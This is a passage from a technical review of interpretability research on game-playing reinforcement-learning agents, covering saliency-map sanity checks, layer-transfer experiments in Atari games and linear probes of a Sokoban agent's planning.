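The third claim was that enemies in Amidar became more salient as they approached the player, which would suggest that the agent had learned to recognise nearby threats. Atrey and colleagues first checked this in 1,000 frames of normal play, using a method that masks whole objects, and found no consistent relation between distance and saliency for the five enemies. They then moved enemies closer or further away, and the correlations were all between −0.063 and 0.039.

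With Greydanus and colleagues' blurring method, closer enemies did tend to be more salient in normal play, with correlations between distance and saliency of −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers changed the enemies' positions directly, the correlations shrank to between −0.13 and 0.13, with no consistent direction. Something else that varied with distance in normal play, such as the player's place in the maze, may have produced the original correlations. A person watching the maps could easily have interpreted the pattern as a response to danger.

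### A testable claim about the paddle

Atrey and colleagues recommend putting every claim based on a saliency map into the same form:

X is salient ⇒ the agent has learned R, which results in behaviour B

Any of the three parts can turn out to be false: X, a set of things on the screen; R, what the network is supposed to represent about them; or B, something the agent does over many frames.

"The pre-trained agent attends to the paddle" describes only what is salient. A full explanation would also include what the network has learned and how that affects its behavior. In Breakout, the paddle might be salient because the network has learned where it is relative to the ball's landing point, and so moves the paddle under the ball. But a network trained on human play might instead rely on the simpler strategy of continuing the paddle's last movement. The paddle would be salient in both cases,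 but the two explanations predict different responses to changes in the four input frames.

| Change to the frames | Network compares paddle and ball | Network continues the last movement |
|---|---|---|
| Put the paddle on the other side of the landing point, with the same motion | Action reverses | Action stays the same |
| Reverse the paddle's motion but keep its final position | Action stays mostly the same | Action reverses |
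| Move the ball's path to the other side and leave the paddle alone | Action reverses | Action stays the same |

These tests may not need Toybox, although it includes Breakout. Atrey and colleagues note that one could reproduce their changes to Breakout by editing the image. De la Cruz and colleagues could have cut the paddle out of their saved frames, pasted it elsewhere and run the networks again.

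Comparing all four networks on the same tests could show where the concept came from. If the classifier already reversed its action when the paddle crossed the landing point, that would be strong evidence that it had learned the relation from human play.

### Randomising the network's weights

A saliency method is no use for studying learning if it gives nearly the same map whatever the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test for this in 2018, using image classifiers. The test makes a saliency map for a trained network, then replaces the weights with random ones one layer at a time, starting from the output layer, and makes a new map after each step until the whole network is random. A method that depends on what the network learned should give very different maps as the learned weights are replaced, but some popular methods failed the test.

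*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) applied the test to five saliency methods that alter the input. It used agents trained by Q-learning on MsPacman, SpaceInvaders, Frostbite and Breakout, with 1,000 states from each game.

| Method | How it alters the frame | Dependence on learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion Sensitivity | Covers one square patch at a time | Clear |
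| Noise Sensitivity (Greydanus and colleagues' method) | Blurs one round patch at a time | Weak for the output layer |
| RISE | Applies many random masks | Clear |
| LIME | Blacks out combinations of segments | Clear on two of three measures |
| SARFA | Altered patches, scored by their effect on the chosen action | Clear |

The third measure of similarity, on which LIME did badly, compares edges within the two maps. LIME divides the frame into segments and gives every pixel in a segment the same value, so its maps have hard edges in the same places even when the network is random. Huber and colleagues think this probably explains the poor score, in which case the score is not evidence that LIME ignores the learned weights.

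The weakness of Noise Sensitivity is more serious, because the output layer most directly influences the agent's choice of action. To find the cause, Huber and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time. Covering the patches in black instead of blurring them made little difference. Measuring only the change in the chosen action's output, instead of adding up the changes for all actions, made the maps depend much more on the output layer.

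The mathematics suggests why. The output layer multiplies the activations of the layer before it by a matrix of weights W. If blurring a patch changes those activations by d, it changes the outputs by Wd, and the saliency is ½‖Wd‖². Suppose that the weights in W are random, with mean 0 and variance σ², and that there are n actions. The expected saliency is then

½nσ²‖d‖²

which depends on how much the activations change but not on the direction of the change. A random output layer will therefore tend to mark the patches that cause large changes in the layer below. A trained output layer may mark many of the same patches if the method adds up its effects on all the actions. The change in a single action's output depends more on the direction of d, because some changes in activation raise that output and others lower it.

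Adding up all the outputs also mixes the agent's estimate of how good the situation is with its estimate of which action is best. Suppose an agent has three actions and chooses the one with the highest output.

| Frame | Left | Stay | Right | Chosen action | Saliency of the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 1 | 0 | Left | – |
| Ball blurred | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | Stay | 0.625 |
| Score blurred | 3 | 2 | 1 | Left | 1.5 |

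Blurring the ball changes what the agent does, while blurring the score raises every output by 1 and has no effect on the choice. Yet the score gets more than twice as much saliency as the ball. Measuring only the chosen action's output would not fully solve this, because the output for "left" still changes when the score is blurred. SARFA is designed to pick out effects specific to the chosen action. None of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues looked at highlighted the displayed score, while maps from all the other methods regularly did.

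De la Cruz and colleagues' paper includes a row of heatmaps from a randomly initialised network, which is an informal version of the randomisation test. Their Breakout maps passed this informal test because they changed clearly with pre-training. The formal test is more demanding because it randomises one layer after another, which can expose a method that is insensitive to a particular layer, and measures similarity over many frames. Huber and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, so their results neither support nor undermine the modified version that de la Cruz and colleagues used.

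Passing either version of the test shows that something the network learned affects the map, but not that the network learned a concept. Training clearly shaped the maps of the agents that relied on hint pixels, but those agents had learned to copy an answer from the top of the screen. Huber and colleagues similarly describe the test as a way to rule out methods that do not work at all, rather than to measure how well a method works.

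To measure a map's accuracy, the researchers hid a frame behind black or random pixels and uncovered it 84 pixels at a time, starting with the most salient. If the map is accurate, the output for the agent's original choice should recover quickly. No method did well in every version of this test. With black pixels in MsPacman, SARFA scored 1.70 for how well it found the pixels relevant to the choice of action, compared with 0.15 for Noise Sensitivity and 0.06 for random maps. With random pixels in Frostbite and SpaceInvaders, random maps scored slightly higher than any of the methods in the main comparison. SARFA did better in both games when the researchers changed how it altered the frame, but its results with black pixels then fell to about the level of random maps. A map's accuracy therefore depends on what covers the image and on whether the map is meant to explain the agent's choice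 or its estimate of the situation.

### Grad-CAM in Seaquest and Breakout

*Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro, 2020) tested Grad-CAM on several agents that played Breakout and Seaquest. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies, rescues divers and has to surface before the oxygen runs out. Guided backpropagation, another gradient-based method, marked the oxygen bar and the divers that the agent had collected, but Grad-CAM marked neither.

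Rosynski and colleagues got their best Grad-CAM maps from the first convolutional layer. Maps from deeper layers located objects less precisely and were more often inverted, marking the background instead of the objects. De la Cruz and colleagues used the third layer, which is the usual choice. Their networks and formula were different, but Rosynski and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about whether that choice suits game agents.

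Grad-CAM is meant to explain a particular action, but Rosynski and colleagues found no visible relation between the areas it marked in Seaquest and the fish that the agent was about to shoot or avoid. They suggest that averaging over the feature maps may hide the difference between objects that affect the current action and objects that the network merely detects.

Even a map that marks the right object can mislead readers about what the agent knows. One Seaquest agent had strong gradients on the oxygen bar when its oxygen was gone, but it had never learned to surface. Rosynski and colleagues say that it recognised the bar as important because an empty bar goes with the end of the game. The agent's knowledge of oxygen could therefore affect its estimate of the return but not its actions.

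A clear map doesn't show that an agent is well trained, either. Rosynski and colleagues developed a variant of Grad-CAM that discards negative gradients as it works backwards through the network. It gave its most interpretable Seaquest maps for an agent that had trained for only 325 games and had chosen about three quarters of its actions at random. It showed no visible highlights for the same kind of agent after 5,300 games. The researchers see this as a way to check early in training that a network is learning. But they list no maps from an untrained network, so some of the clarity may not have come from learning.

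They also dispute Adebayo and colleagues' finding that guided backpropagation works much like an edge detector and depends little on what a network has learned. The maps it produced for their own agents varied with the quality of training and exposed faults in particular layers. This is some evidence that the maps depend on learning, but the experiments they list do not include randomising a trained network layer by layer, which would have answered the criticism directly.

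### Robot arms and a distracting cube

Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, compared saliency maps with how well agents coped with changes to the scene. They trained agents to move simulated Fetch and Jaco robot arms to a red ball. Some trained with random colours and textures on everything but the ball, and some received the arm's joint positions as well as the camera image. The researchers then added a red cube to the scene. If saliency shows what an agent relies on, agents with strong saliency on the cube should have had the most trouble with it.

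| Agent | Saliency on the cube | Success without cube | Success with cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch, random visuals, joint data | Yes | 99.7% | 96.3% |
| Fetch, random visuals, camera only | No | 98.3% | 91.3% |
| Jaco, standard visuals, joint data | Minimal | 99.5% | 25.8% |
| Jaco, standard visuals, camera only | Large | 99.5% | 27.4% |

The two Fetch agents show the opposite of the expected pattern, but the difference between them is small compared with the variation between training runs. The Jaco agents are better evidence. The cube ruined the performance of both, although one agent's map showed almost no saliency on the cube and the other's showed a great deal. The comparison is still imperfect because the maps come from the best of five training runs, while the success rates are averages over all five.

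Altering an image to measure saliency can also distract the agent. When Dai and colleagues blurred patches as Greydanus and colleagues had done, some agents seemed to mistake the blur for the target, so the saliency in those places came from the blur rather than the original scene. Filling each patch with the average of many frames worked better, since it showed roughly what the agent would expect to see there.

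### Comparing maps with human gaze

Most of these studies judged at least some of their maps by eye. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, instead measured how closely agents' maps match where people look. Using eye-tracking data from expert players of six Atari games, they trained a separate network to predict where a person would look in any frame. This let them compare people and agents on frames from the agents' own games. They made the agents' maps with Greydanus and colleagues' method and computed the pixel-by-pixel correlation between these and the predicted human maps on 100 frames per game.

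The average correlation was 0.170 before any training and 0.320 after training with reward alone. More than half of the final similarity was therefore present in untrained networks, probably because random filters respond to the bright, high-contrast objects that people also tend to look at. The final correlation was also much lower than the average of 0.924 between maps from agents trained with different random seeds.

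During training, the agents' saliency maps became more similar to human gaze as their scores rose, with an average correlation of 0.813. Since both rise with training, this does not show that one causes the other. Comparing finished agents trained with different algorithms is more informative. The average correlation in that comparison was 0.631 across five games, so better agents seem to have somewhat more human-like maps.

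Settings that have nothing to do with perception can also change the maps. In Breakout, saliency was mainly on the ball for agents with a discount factor of 0.9. For agents with a factor of 0.9999, which makes distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones, saliency was on the number of lives left. If a pre-trained agent and an agent trained from scratch used different discount factors, their maps could differ for that reason alone.

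Guo and colleagues also looked at frames just before an agent lost a life. In MsPacman, the agents' maps were more human-like in these frames than in ordinary play. In one example, both the agent's map and the human map marked Pac-Man and a nearby ghost, but the agent still ran into the ghost. In Montezuma's Revenge, the maps became less human-like before a failure, and in one example the agent missed an enemy that a person would have watched. The researchers suggest that comparing the maps with human gaze can help separate failures of perception from failures of decision-making.

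Comparing saliency maps with human gaze could also help test agents pre-trained on human play. If these agents inherit some of the way people see a game, their maps might match human gaze better than those of agents trained from scratch to the same score. Nobody in these studies made that comparison, and the result might be hard to interpret. Guo and colleagues say that players seldom look directly at the character they control, but the paddle, which the player controls, stood out in the maps of de la Cruz and colleagues' classifiers. A network can learn to predict a person's key presses without relying on the same parts of the screen that the person looks at.

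### Maps as a source of hypotheses

Atrey and colleagues still consider saliency maps useful as an exploratory tool, which can suggest explanations for researchers to test by other means. Guo and colleagues agree, and add that researchers can look for hypotheses in frames where an agent's map differs sharply from human gaze.

Saliency maps have helped researchers find faults in how agents were built or trained. Greydanus and colleagues noticed that their weak MsPacman agents had no saliency on the ghosts. They checked the rewards and found that the agents received 0 when a ghost caught them, so the agents had little reason to learn that ghosts were dangerous. Rosynski and colleagues found two programming errors in an agent that was scoring more than 3,000 points in Seaquest, which they would not have suspected from its score. The maps for the part of the network that estimates the value of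 a situation looked chaotic, and the researchers traced the problem to layers they had connected wrongly. In both cases, the researchers used the maps to decide where to look, then confirmed the fault by checking the reward or the code.

One could run the same kind of check on De la Cruz and colleagues' maps. To find out why their Pong classifier marked the opponent's paddle, one could move only that paddle in the saved frames and see whether the classifier predicts a different key press.

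## Which layers carry the benefit: reused layers and weight changes

A heatmap depends on a formula and on how someone reads it. De la Cruz and colleagues also took two measurements that don't use heatmaps. First, they copied only some of the pre-trained layers into the agent, started the others from random weights, and measured how much of the speed-up remained. If copying only the first layer gives the full speed-up, copying the layers above it adds no measurable benefit. Second, they compared each layer's weights before and after reinforcement learning. If the weights hardly change, the layer may still compute much of what it computed after pre-training.

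### Pong, Freeway and Beamrider

In a 2017 study, de la Cruz and colleagues recorded a non-expert playing Pong, Beamrider (a space shooter) and Freeway (a game about a chicken crossing a busy road). Five rounds of at most five minutes each produced 10,241 to 11,265 frames per game. They trained a classifier to predict the player's actions and copied its weights into two kinds of agent. One was a deep Q-network (DQN), which combines Q-learning with the standard Atari network. The other was an A3C agent with memory cells between its fully connected layer and its outputs.

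Pre-training sped up learning in five of the six combinations of algorithm and game. DQN's average reward rose in all three games, although the rise in Beamrider was not statistically significant. A3C improved a great deal in Pong and less in Beamrider. It did not improve in Freeway, where it also plays poorly without pre-training. The researchers had expected this because they thought A3C struggled in Freeway with exploring the game rather than with learning features.

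The agents in the 2018 study may have learned faster only because they began by roughly imitating the player. The 2017 A3C results help address this problem because those agents received only the hidden layers. Their memory cells and outputs started from random weights, so their faster learning in Pong and Beamrider must have come from something in the hidden layers.

In Pong, DQN agents that started without the classifier's output layer lost their early advantage but converged just as quickly as agents that had it. That layer was a poor fit for DQN because it scores how likely the player is to press each key, while DQN's outputs should estimate returns. DQN also chooses all its actions at random when training begins and becomes less random over a million steps, so a copied policy has little influence on the first data it collects.

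The pre-trained DQN agents had another advantage because the researchers loaded the human recordings into the store of past experience from which DQN learns. But agents that trained on the same recordings by Q-learning, without the classifier's weights, learned Pong and Freeway no faster than the baseline, so the recordings alone do not explain the gain in those two games.

### Pre-training on random play

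To find out whether the human player mattered, the researchers pre-trained another Pong network on the actions of a random player. The DQN agent that started from this network did worse than one with no pre-training, although it seemed to reach a similar policy eventually. They concluded that the demonstrator must be somewhat competent for the network to learn useful features.

This control counts against the idea that any long training on Pong frames would help, whether by scaling the weights well or by producing edge filters. But random actions are unrelated to what is on the screen, so the network can fit them only by memorising individual frames, which may leave the weights worse than random ones. The frames also differ, because a random player misses most balls and produces few rallies. Shuffling the human player's actions among the original frames would have kept the images the same.

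Raghu and colleagues' rescaled random weights would control for scale more directly. *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* applied this control at different depths. In convolutional networks trained on large datasets, copied weights had no advantage over rescaled random ones at any depth. On the medical dataset most like ImageNet, however, all the models showed evidence of feature reuse. An Atari agent resembles both cases, since it trains on millions of frames but plays the same game as the person, so we can't predict from image classifiers how this control would turn out.

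Pre-training on a single five-minute round of human play (2,253 frames of Pong or 2,232 of Beamrider) still improved the A3C agents' learning in both games. In Beamrider, one round worked as well as all five. The classifier saw each Pong frame about 3,550 times on average during pre-training, so it could easily have memorised the frames.

Five minutes may be enough to learn to find a ball and two paddles, but Beamrider has levels of varying difficulty, and one short round probably covers only a few of them. If four more rounds didn't help, the useful features were probably ones an agent would learn from any stretch of play, such as the appearance of the player's ship or simple patterns of contrast.

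### How far the weights moved

For each hidden layer of the A3C agents, the researchers calculated the mean squared difference between the starting and final weights:

d = (1/n) Σᵢ (wᵢ,start − wᵢ,final)²

where n is the number of weights in the layer. The table gives the results in thousandths.

| Layer | Pong, random start | Pong, pre-trained start | Beamrider, random start | Beamrider, pre-trained start |
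|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 10.3 | 3.94 | 33.2 | 25.3 |
| Convolution 2 | 8.02 | 0.800 | 8.50 | 4.35 |
| Convolution 3 | 7.13 | 0.326 | 7.11 | 2.39 |
| Fully connected | 0.957 | 0.0754 | 1.07 | 0.329 |

The pre-trained weights moved less than randomly initialized ones in every layer. In Pong's third convolutional layer, the squared distance was 22 times smaller, which means a typical weight moved by about 0.018 instead of 0.084. In Beamrider, the squared distances differed by at most about threefold. De la Cruz and colleagues also compared pictures of the first-layer filters in Pong before and after reinforcement learning. They found that the filters looked alike and concluded that the agent had retained features from pre-training.

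The measurements show that the weights stayed close to their starting values, but they don't show why, partly because the distance depends on the size of the weights. Suppose one layer has weights of about 0.1 that move by 0.05, and another has weights of about 0.02 that move by 0.01. Both have moved by half their size, but the distance is 25 times greater for the larger weights. The paper does not give the size of the starting weights. The pre-trained weights would have to be much smaller than the random ones to explain the Pong figures, which seems unlikely, but dividing each distance by the average squared starting weight would have shown whether size was the explanation.

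Weights also change little when gradients are small, which can happen for reasons other than good features. In A3C, updates are small when the advantage is close to zero, as it often is for an agent that wins almost every point in Pong. If pre-training helps an agent reach that level sooner, the agent may spend more of its training making small updates. Faster learning, whatever its source, could then cause the small weight change. In the extreme case, a filter that never activates has a gradient of zero, so its weights stay the same even though it contributes nothing.

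A network's features can change even when its weights stay close to their pre-trained values. Neyshabur and colleagues measured the distance between whole networks after training on chest X-rays. The fine-tuned network ended 237 units from the pre-trained weights, compared with 598 for a network trained from scratch. Yet the fine-tuned network's features in the last group of layers had little in common with the pre-trained ones. Large weight changes can also leave a network's behaviour unchanged. In a network like the Atari one, doubling a filter's weights and bias and halving the weights applied to its output would have no effect on behaviour, but the measured distance would be large.

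In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) proposed a test of whether a layer's changes during training matter. After training an image classifier, they reset only one layer to its starting weights and measured the accuracy again without retraining. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, resetting the first layer ruined the accuracy, while resetting any other layer did little harm. How far a layer's weights had moved during training did not obviously predict whether resetting them would matter. One of their distance measures was the square root of the one that de la Cruz and colleagues used.

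The researchers could have used the same test to check whether the Pong agent still relied on what it learned from the human player, by putting the classifier's third layer back into the finished agent and having it play. If it still won, reinforcement learning had not needed to change that layer. They would also have needed to reset the third layer of an agent trained from scratch to its random starting weights, because some layers work just as well with those weights. The test is practical for reinforcement learning agents, since Dai and colleagues applied it to their robot arms.

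### Copying one more layer at a time

In 2018, de la Cruz and colleagues looked for the useful layers by copying progressively more of the network: the first convolutional layer, the first two, all three, all three plus the fully connected layer, and finally the whole classifier, including its action outputs. Every layer continued to train afterwards.

| Game | Result |
|---|---|
| Pong | Learning improved with each additional layer |
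| MsPacman | Copying only the first layer gave the worst result |
| NameThisGame | Copying only the first layer gave the best result |
| Asterix | Copying the whole network worked best, and partial copies did about as well as the baseline |
| Breakout and SpaceInvaders | No clear difference |

The NameThisGame result can be explained without high-level concepts. The first layer holds less than 1 per cent of the network's weights, and Raghu and colleagues had replaced the first layer of their image classifier with synthetic edge filters without loss. Some of the improvement over the baseline also came from the new reward treatment.

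In MsPacman and Pong, the higher layers did seem to contribute. De la Cruz and colleagues point out that higher layers tend to learn features specific to a task, and that their classifier and agent used the same game. But the classifier and agent also used the same game in NameThisGame, where copying more layers made the result worse. Each game had only four runs per condition, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

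A partial copy can perform poorly even when the copied layers contain useful features. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* found that copied layers with fixed weights can fail because their features are too specific to the original task, or because the cut separates neighbouring layers that had adapted to each other during training. Fine-tuning lets the layers adapt again, but the agent might still lose training time while they do. This could explain why only the complete network did well in Asterix.

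In a 2019 follow-up, de la Cruz and colleagues tested the output layers again by leaving out both the action outputs and the return estimate and copying everything below them. In MsPacman, agents pre-trained to imitate the player and predict returns did worse without their output layers, but in Pong, leaving them out made little difference. The researchers suggest that MsPacman requires more exploration and strategy, so good features are less useful there without some idea of how to act.

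Part of the benefit in MsPacman therefore seems to have come from a ready-made policy, a ready-made estimate of returns, or both. The two outputs were removed together, so the result can't show which mattered. A good starting policy may also have been more valuable to these agents because it gave them better games of their own to imitate. But the 2018 agents had beaten the baseline in MsPacman with only hidden layers copied, so the output layers were probably not the only source of the benefit.

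### Copying layers between different games

All of these agents trained on the game that the person had played, so their copied layers could have held knowledge specific to that game or features useful in many games. Moving the layers to a different game is one way to distinguish between these possibilities.

In *How Transferable are the Representations Learned by Deep Q Agents?*, Tyo and Lipton (2020) trained agents on three Atari games, Berzerk, Krull and River Raid, using Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, with a five-layer network. They then copied the first two or first four layers into a new agent, for the same game or another one, and either froze or fine-tuned the copied layers. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 111 trials.

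The effect depended mainly on the game the new agent had to learn. Copied layers usually helped in Krull, made almost no difference in Berzerk and did harm in River Raid. Layers from Berzerk helped agents learn Krull, but not the reverse. When the researchers copied and fine-tuned only two layers for Krull, those from Berzerk worked better than those from Krull itself.

Fine-tuning was generally better than freezing. In River Raid, frozen layers hurt performance in all six conditions and fine-tuned layers in two of six, although Tyo and Lipton also say that the baseline beat every fine-tuned agent. With four frozen layers, no agent learned a useful policy, even when the layers came from an agent that already played River Raid well. That agent's output layer had used the same features, so a good solution existed, but the new agents didn't find it. This shows that copied layers can contain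 the features an agent needs without speeding up its learning.

The River Raid result weakens one of Tyo and Lipton's conclusions. They infer that the difficulty of Berzerk lies entirely in learning a policy, because even layers trained on Berzerk did not help new agents learn the game. But the River Raid result suggests that agents can also fail to benefit because they have trouble learning from copied features.

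Sabatelli and Geurts (2021), in *On The Transferability of Deep-Q Networks*, found a similar problem in a much simpler game, in which DQN agents moved a paddle to catch a falling ball on a 21 by 21 grid. They replaced a trained agent's output layer with random weights and trained it again on the same game. Training only the new output layer restored near-perfect play almost at once in all four versions of the game, so the lower layers contained what the agent needed. When they trained every layer, the agents ended up worse than agents trained from scratch. In a version with a noisy background, the retrained agents caught about 80 per cent of the balls, while agents trained from scratch caught nearly all of them.

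Sabatelli and Geurts think that the trained layers and the random output layer failed to adapt to each other. That cannot always happen, because de la Cruz and colleagues' DQN agents learned Pong faster even with a random output layer. Freezing worked better than fine-tuning in the catching game, whereas Tyo and Lipton usually found the opposite.

Sabatelli and Geurts also transferred networks between ten Atari games, using two other forms of Q-learning, and fine-tuned every layer. They measured the relative change in total reward compared with training from scratch. Most transfers did harm or had little effect, and the similarity of two games did not predict whether transfer between them would help.

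| Transfer | With DQV-Learning | With double DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist to James Bond | +97% | −6% |
| James Bond to Bank Heist | −12% | −15% |
| Bank Heist to MsPacman | −9% | 0% |
| MsPacman to Bank Heist | −99% | −17% |
| Pong to James Bond | +90% | −17% |

Bank Heist and MsPacman are both maze games, but pre-training on either one didn't help with the other. Pong looks nothing like James Bond, a driving and shooting game, but reusing layers trained on Pong nearly doubled the total reward in James Bond under one algorithm. Knowledge of paddles is very unlikely to explain that gain, so pre-training can produce large gains even when the two tasks share no high-level concept.

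The researchers attribute such successes to the game the agent has to learn, rather than to the copied features. As evidence, they cite a version of the catching game that gives a reward only after five catches in a row. Agents trained from scratch did not improve at all, while agents pre-trained on the ordinary version did. But the copied features could explain this too. The pre-trained agent's network could already locate the ball, which an agent trained from scratch has little chance to learn when it almost never earns a reward.

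### What a useful layer might represent

Copying experiments can show which layers contain useful weights, and a layer's position in the network limits what its weights can represent. A first-layer filter in the Atari network could detect an edge or a small moving ball, but not the ball's position relative to a distant paddle. Even in the third layer, each filter covers a patch less than half the width of the screen. When the ball and paddle are too far apart to fit in one patch, the network can relate their positions only in the fully connected layer.

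In Pong, copying the fully connected layer as well as the convolutional ones improved learning. The fully connected layer may have learned a relation such as "the ball will pass above the paddle", or it may have learned only to continue the paddle's last movement. The gain could also have come from well-scaled weights, since this layer holds most of the network's weights. All three could produce the same learning curve.

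The scale explanation would be easy to test by copying the convolutional layers and giving the fully connected layer rescaled random weights. If that agent learned more slowly than one with the pre-trained weights, scale alone would not account for the gain. Telling the other two explanations apart would still require moving the ball or the paddle in the input.

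## Concepts in agents that had no pre-training: Sokoban and chess

A probe can test whether a network encodes a named concept, such as the relation "the ball will pass above the paddle", whereas copying layers can show only that the weights are useful. Two detailed probing studies examined game-playing networks that had no pre-training. One network learned the puzzle game Sokoban from reward, and the other, AlphaZero, learned chess by playing against itself. Both developed concepts at least as abstract as any proposed for the Atari agents, so a high-level concept in a fine-tuned agent need not have come from pre-training.

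### Training a probe and checking its score

To train a probe, a researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the activations g of one layer, and labels each input with the correct value of the concept. The network's own weights stay fixed. If the concept has several classes, a linear probe computes a score for each class k:

lₖ = wₖ · g

Here wₖ is a list of weights, one for each activation, and training adjusts these weights so that the correct class tends to get the highest score. If the concept is a number c, the probe instead predicts ĉ = w · g + b, and the usual measure of accuracy is

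r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c̄ is the average value of the concept. An r² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the probe does no better than always answering with the average.

A layer can have thousands of activations, enough for a probe to memorise its training examples, so researchers measure accuracy on held-out data. They also need to compare this accuracy with that of a probe trained on the raw input. A layer can't add information about the input, but it can make that information easier for a simple probe to read. The improvement over the raw input measures how much easier.

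Probing a randomly initialised network is a further control. In AlphaZero, for example, the input has 7,616 numbers and each later layer has 16,384, so a probe has more numbers to use in a later layer than in the input, even if the network is untrained.

Hewitt and Liang proposed another control in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They trained a second probe on arbitrary labels, which it can learn only by memorising, and subtracted its accuracy from that of the real probe. They called the difference selectivity. In one test, probes identified parts of speech about as accurately from random representations as from a layer of the language model ELMo, but selectivity was much higher for the ELMo layer. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a clean result on a task where guessing is right half the time. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored between 49.8 and 50.2 per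 cent, and the real probes scored at least 99.97 per cent.

### Predicting an agent's route in Sokoban

A Sokoban player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 by 8 grid with walls. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied whether an agent can learn to plan in this game even though its design includes no explicit model of what its actions will do.

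Their agent uses a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019). It has three recurrent layers, which carry information from one step to the next, and each layer stores 32 activations for every square of the board. The network runs through these layers three times before each move. The agent gained 10 points for solving a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target, and lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step. After 250 million steps of training, it solved 97.3 per cent of levels it had not seen.

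The input already labelled each square as a wall, a box, a target and so on, so the agent didn't have to learn to recognise a box. Bush and colleagues instead probed for two concepts about the future of each square:

- agent approach direction, the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square;
- box push direction, the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

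Each concept has five classes: up, down, left, right and never. The researchers got the labels by recording what the agent did in the rest of the episode. The 1 by 1 probe uses only the 32 activations at the square it classifies and has 160 weights. The 3 by 3 probe also uses the neighbouring squares and has 1,440 weights. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes from other levels. For comparison, they trained probes of the same shapes on the raw input.

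The agent never visits many of the squares, so a probe could often be right by always answering "never". To avoid rewarding this, the researchers used the F1 score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the probe's predictions of a class that are correct, and R is the share of the squares in that class that it finds. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the five classes. These results come from averaging the published scores for each class.

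| Concept and probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach, 1 by 1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent approach, 3 by 3 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box push, 1 by 1 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box push, 3 by 3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

With box pushes, the 1 by 1 probe on the raw input found 99.8 per cent of the "never" squares but none of the squares from which a box would go up, down or left. Comparing 1 by 1 probes favours the agent, because the raw input at a square describes only that square, while the agent's activations there already combine information from across the board. The 3 by 3 comparison is fairer, and the gap is still large. Widening the probe helped much less with the agent's activations than with the raw input, which suggests that the agent stores its prediction for each square at that square.

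The researchers also trained probes to predict the agent's action between 1 and 10 steps ahead from a whole layer. Even with 10,240 weights, these probes did only slightly better than probes on the raw input. The agent therefore seems to represent its plan more as directions tied to squares on the board than as a list of moves. This failure also makes the successful probes more convincing, because it shows that a large probe does not find every concept researchers look for.

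### Editing the plan

The weights of a trained probe can also serve as a tool for intervention. To make the agent represent a square as class k, Bush and colleagues added that class's weights to the activations at the square:

g′ = g + wₖ

The researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one. In some levels, the routes were paths for the agent to walk, and in others they were ways to push the last box to its target. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers added the "never" weights to squares on the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random weights of similar overall size.

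| Layer edited | Walking route, probe weights | Walking route, random weights | Box route, probe weights | Box route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe weights did far better than random weights in most cases, but random weights often worked too, so merely disturbing the network can sometimes make the agent take the longer route. The 200 levels of each type were also rotations and reflections of only 25 designs. The 1 by 1 probes predicted box pushes about equally well from layers 1 and 3, but editing layer 3 changed the route much more often. A probe's score is therefore a poor guide to how strongly behaviour depends on the information the probe detects.

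In another experiment, the edits made the agent play better, which a random disturbance is unlikely to do. The experiment used 200 levels with a box beside a target at the entrance to a corridor. Pushing the box straight onto the target blocked the corridor and made the level unsolvable. The agent solved none of the levels when it started moving immediately, but solved most of them when the researchers made it wait a few steps first. Adding the right probe weights allowed it to solve levels without waiting, although the effect depended on the layer and the concept.

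There is strong evidence that the agent represents a plan and uses it, but how it arrives at the plan is less certain. Bush and colleagues saw the decoded routes grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, and saw the agent drop routes that would not work. They compare this to a search from both ends. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) studied another agent of the same design and also found that editing the predicted box directions changed where the boxes went. But it found very limited evidence of search and no mechanism for comparing the value of different plans.

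### When the Sokoban concepts appeared

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent after every million training steps for the first 50 million and trained new probes on each copy. Most of the improvement in the probes' scores came early in this period. The agent also began to solve more levels when it had to wait five steps before moving, and across the copies this benefit was strongly correlated with the probes' scores. Both could have risen because the agent was improving at the game, so the correlation is weaker evidence than the interventions.

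The earliest copies come close to an untrained baseline, but the labels complicate the comparison because they depend on what the agent will do. An agent that has barely started training moves almost at random, so no probe could predict its route well, whatever its network represented. Running every copy on games recorded from the final agent would give all the probes the same labels. De la Cruz and colleagues similarly used the same frames for all their heatmaps.

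### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

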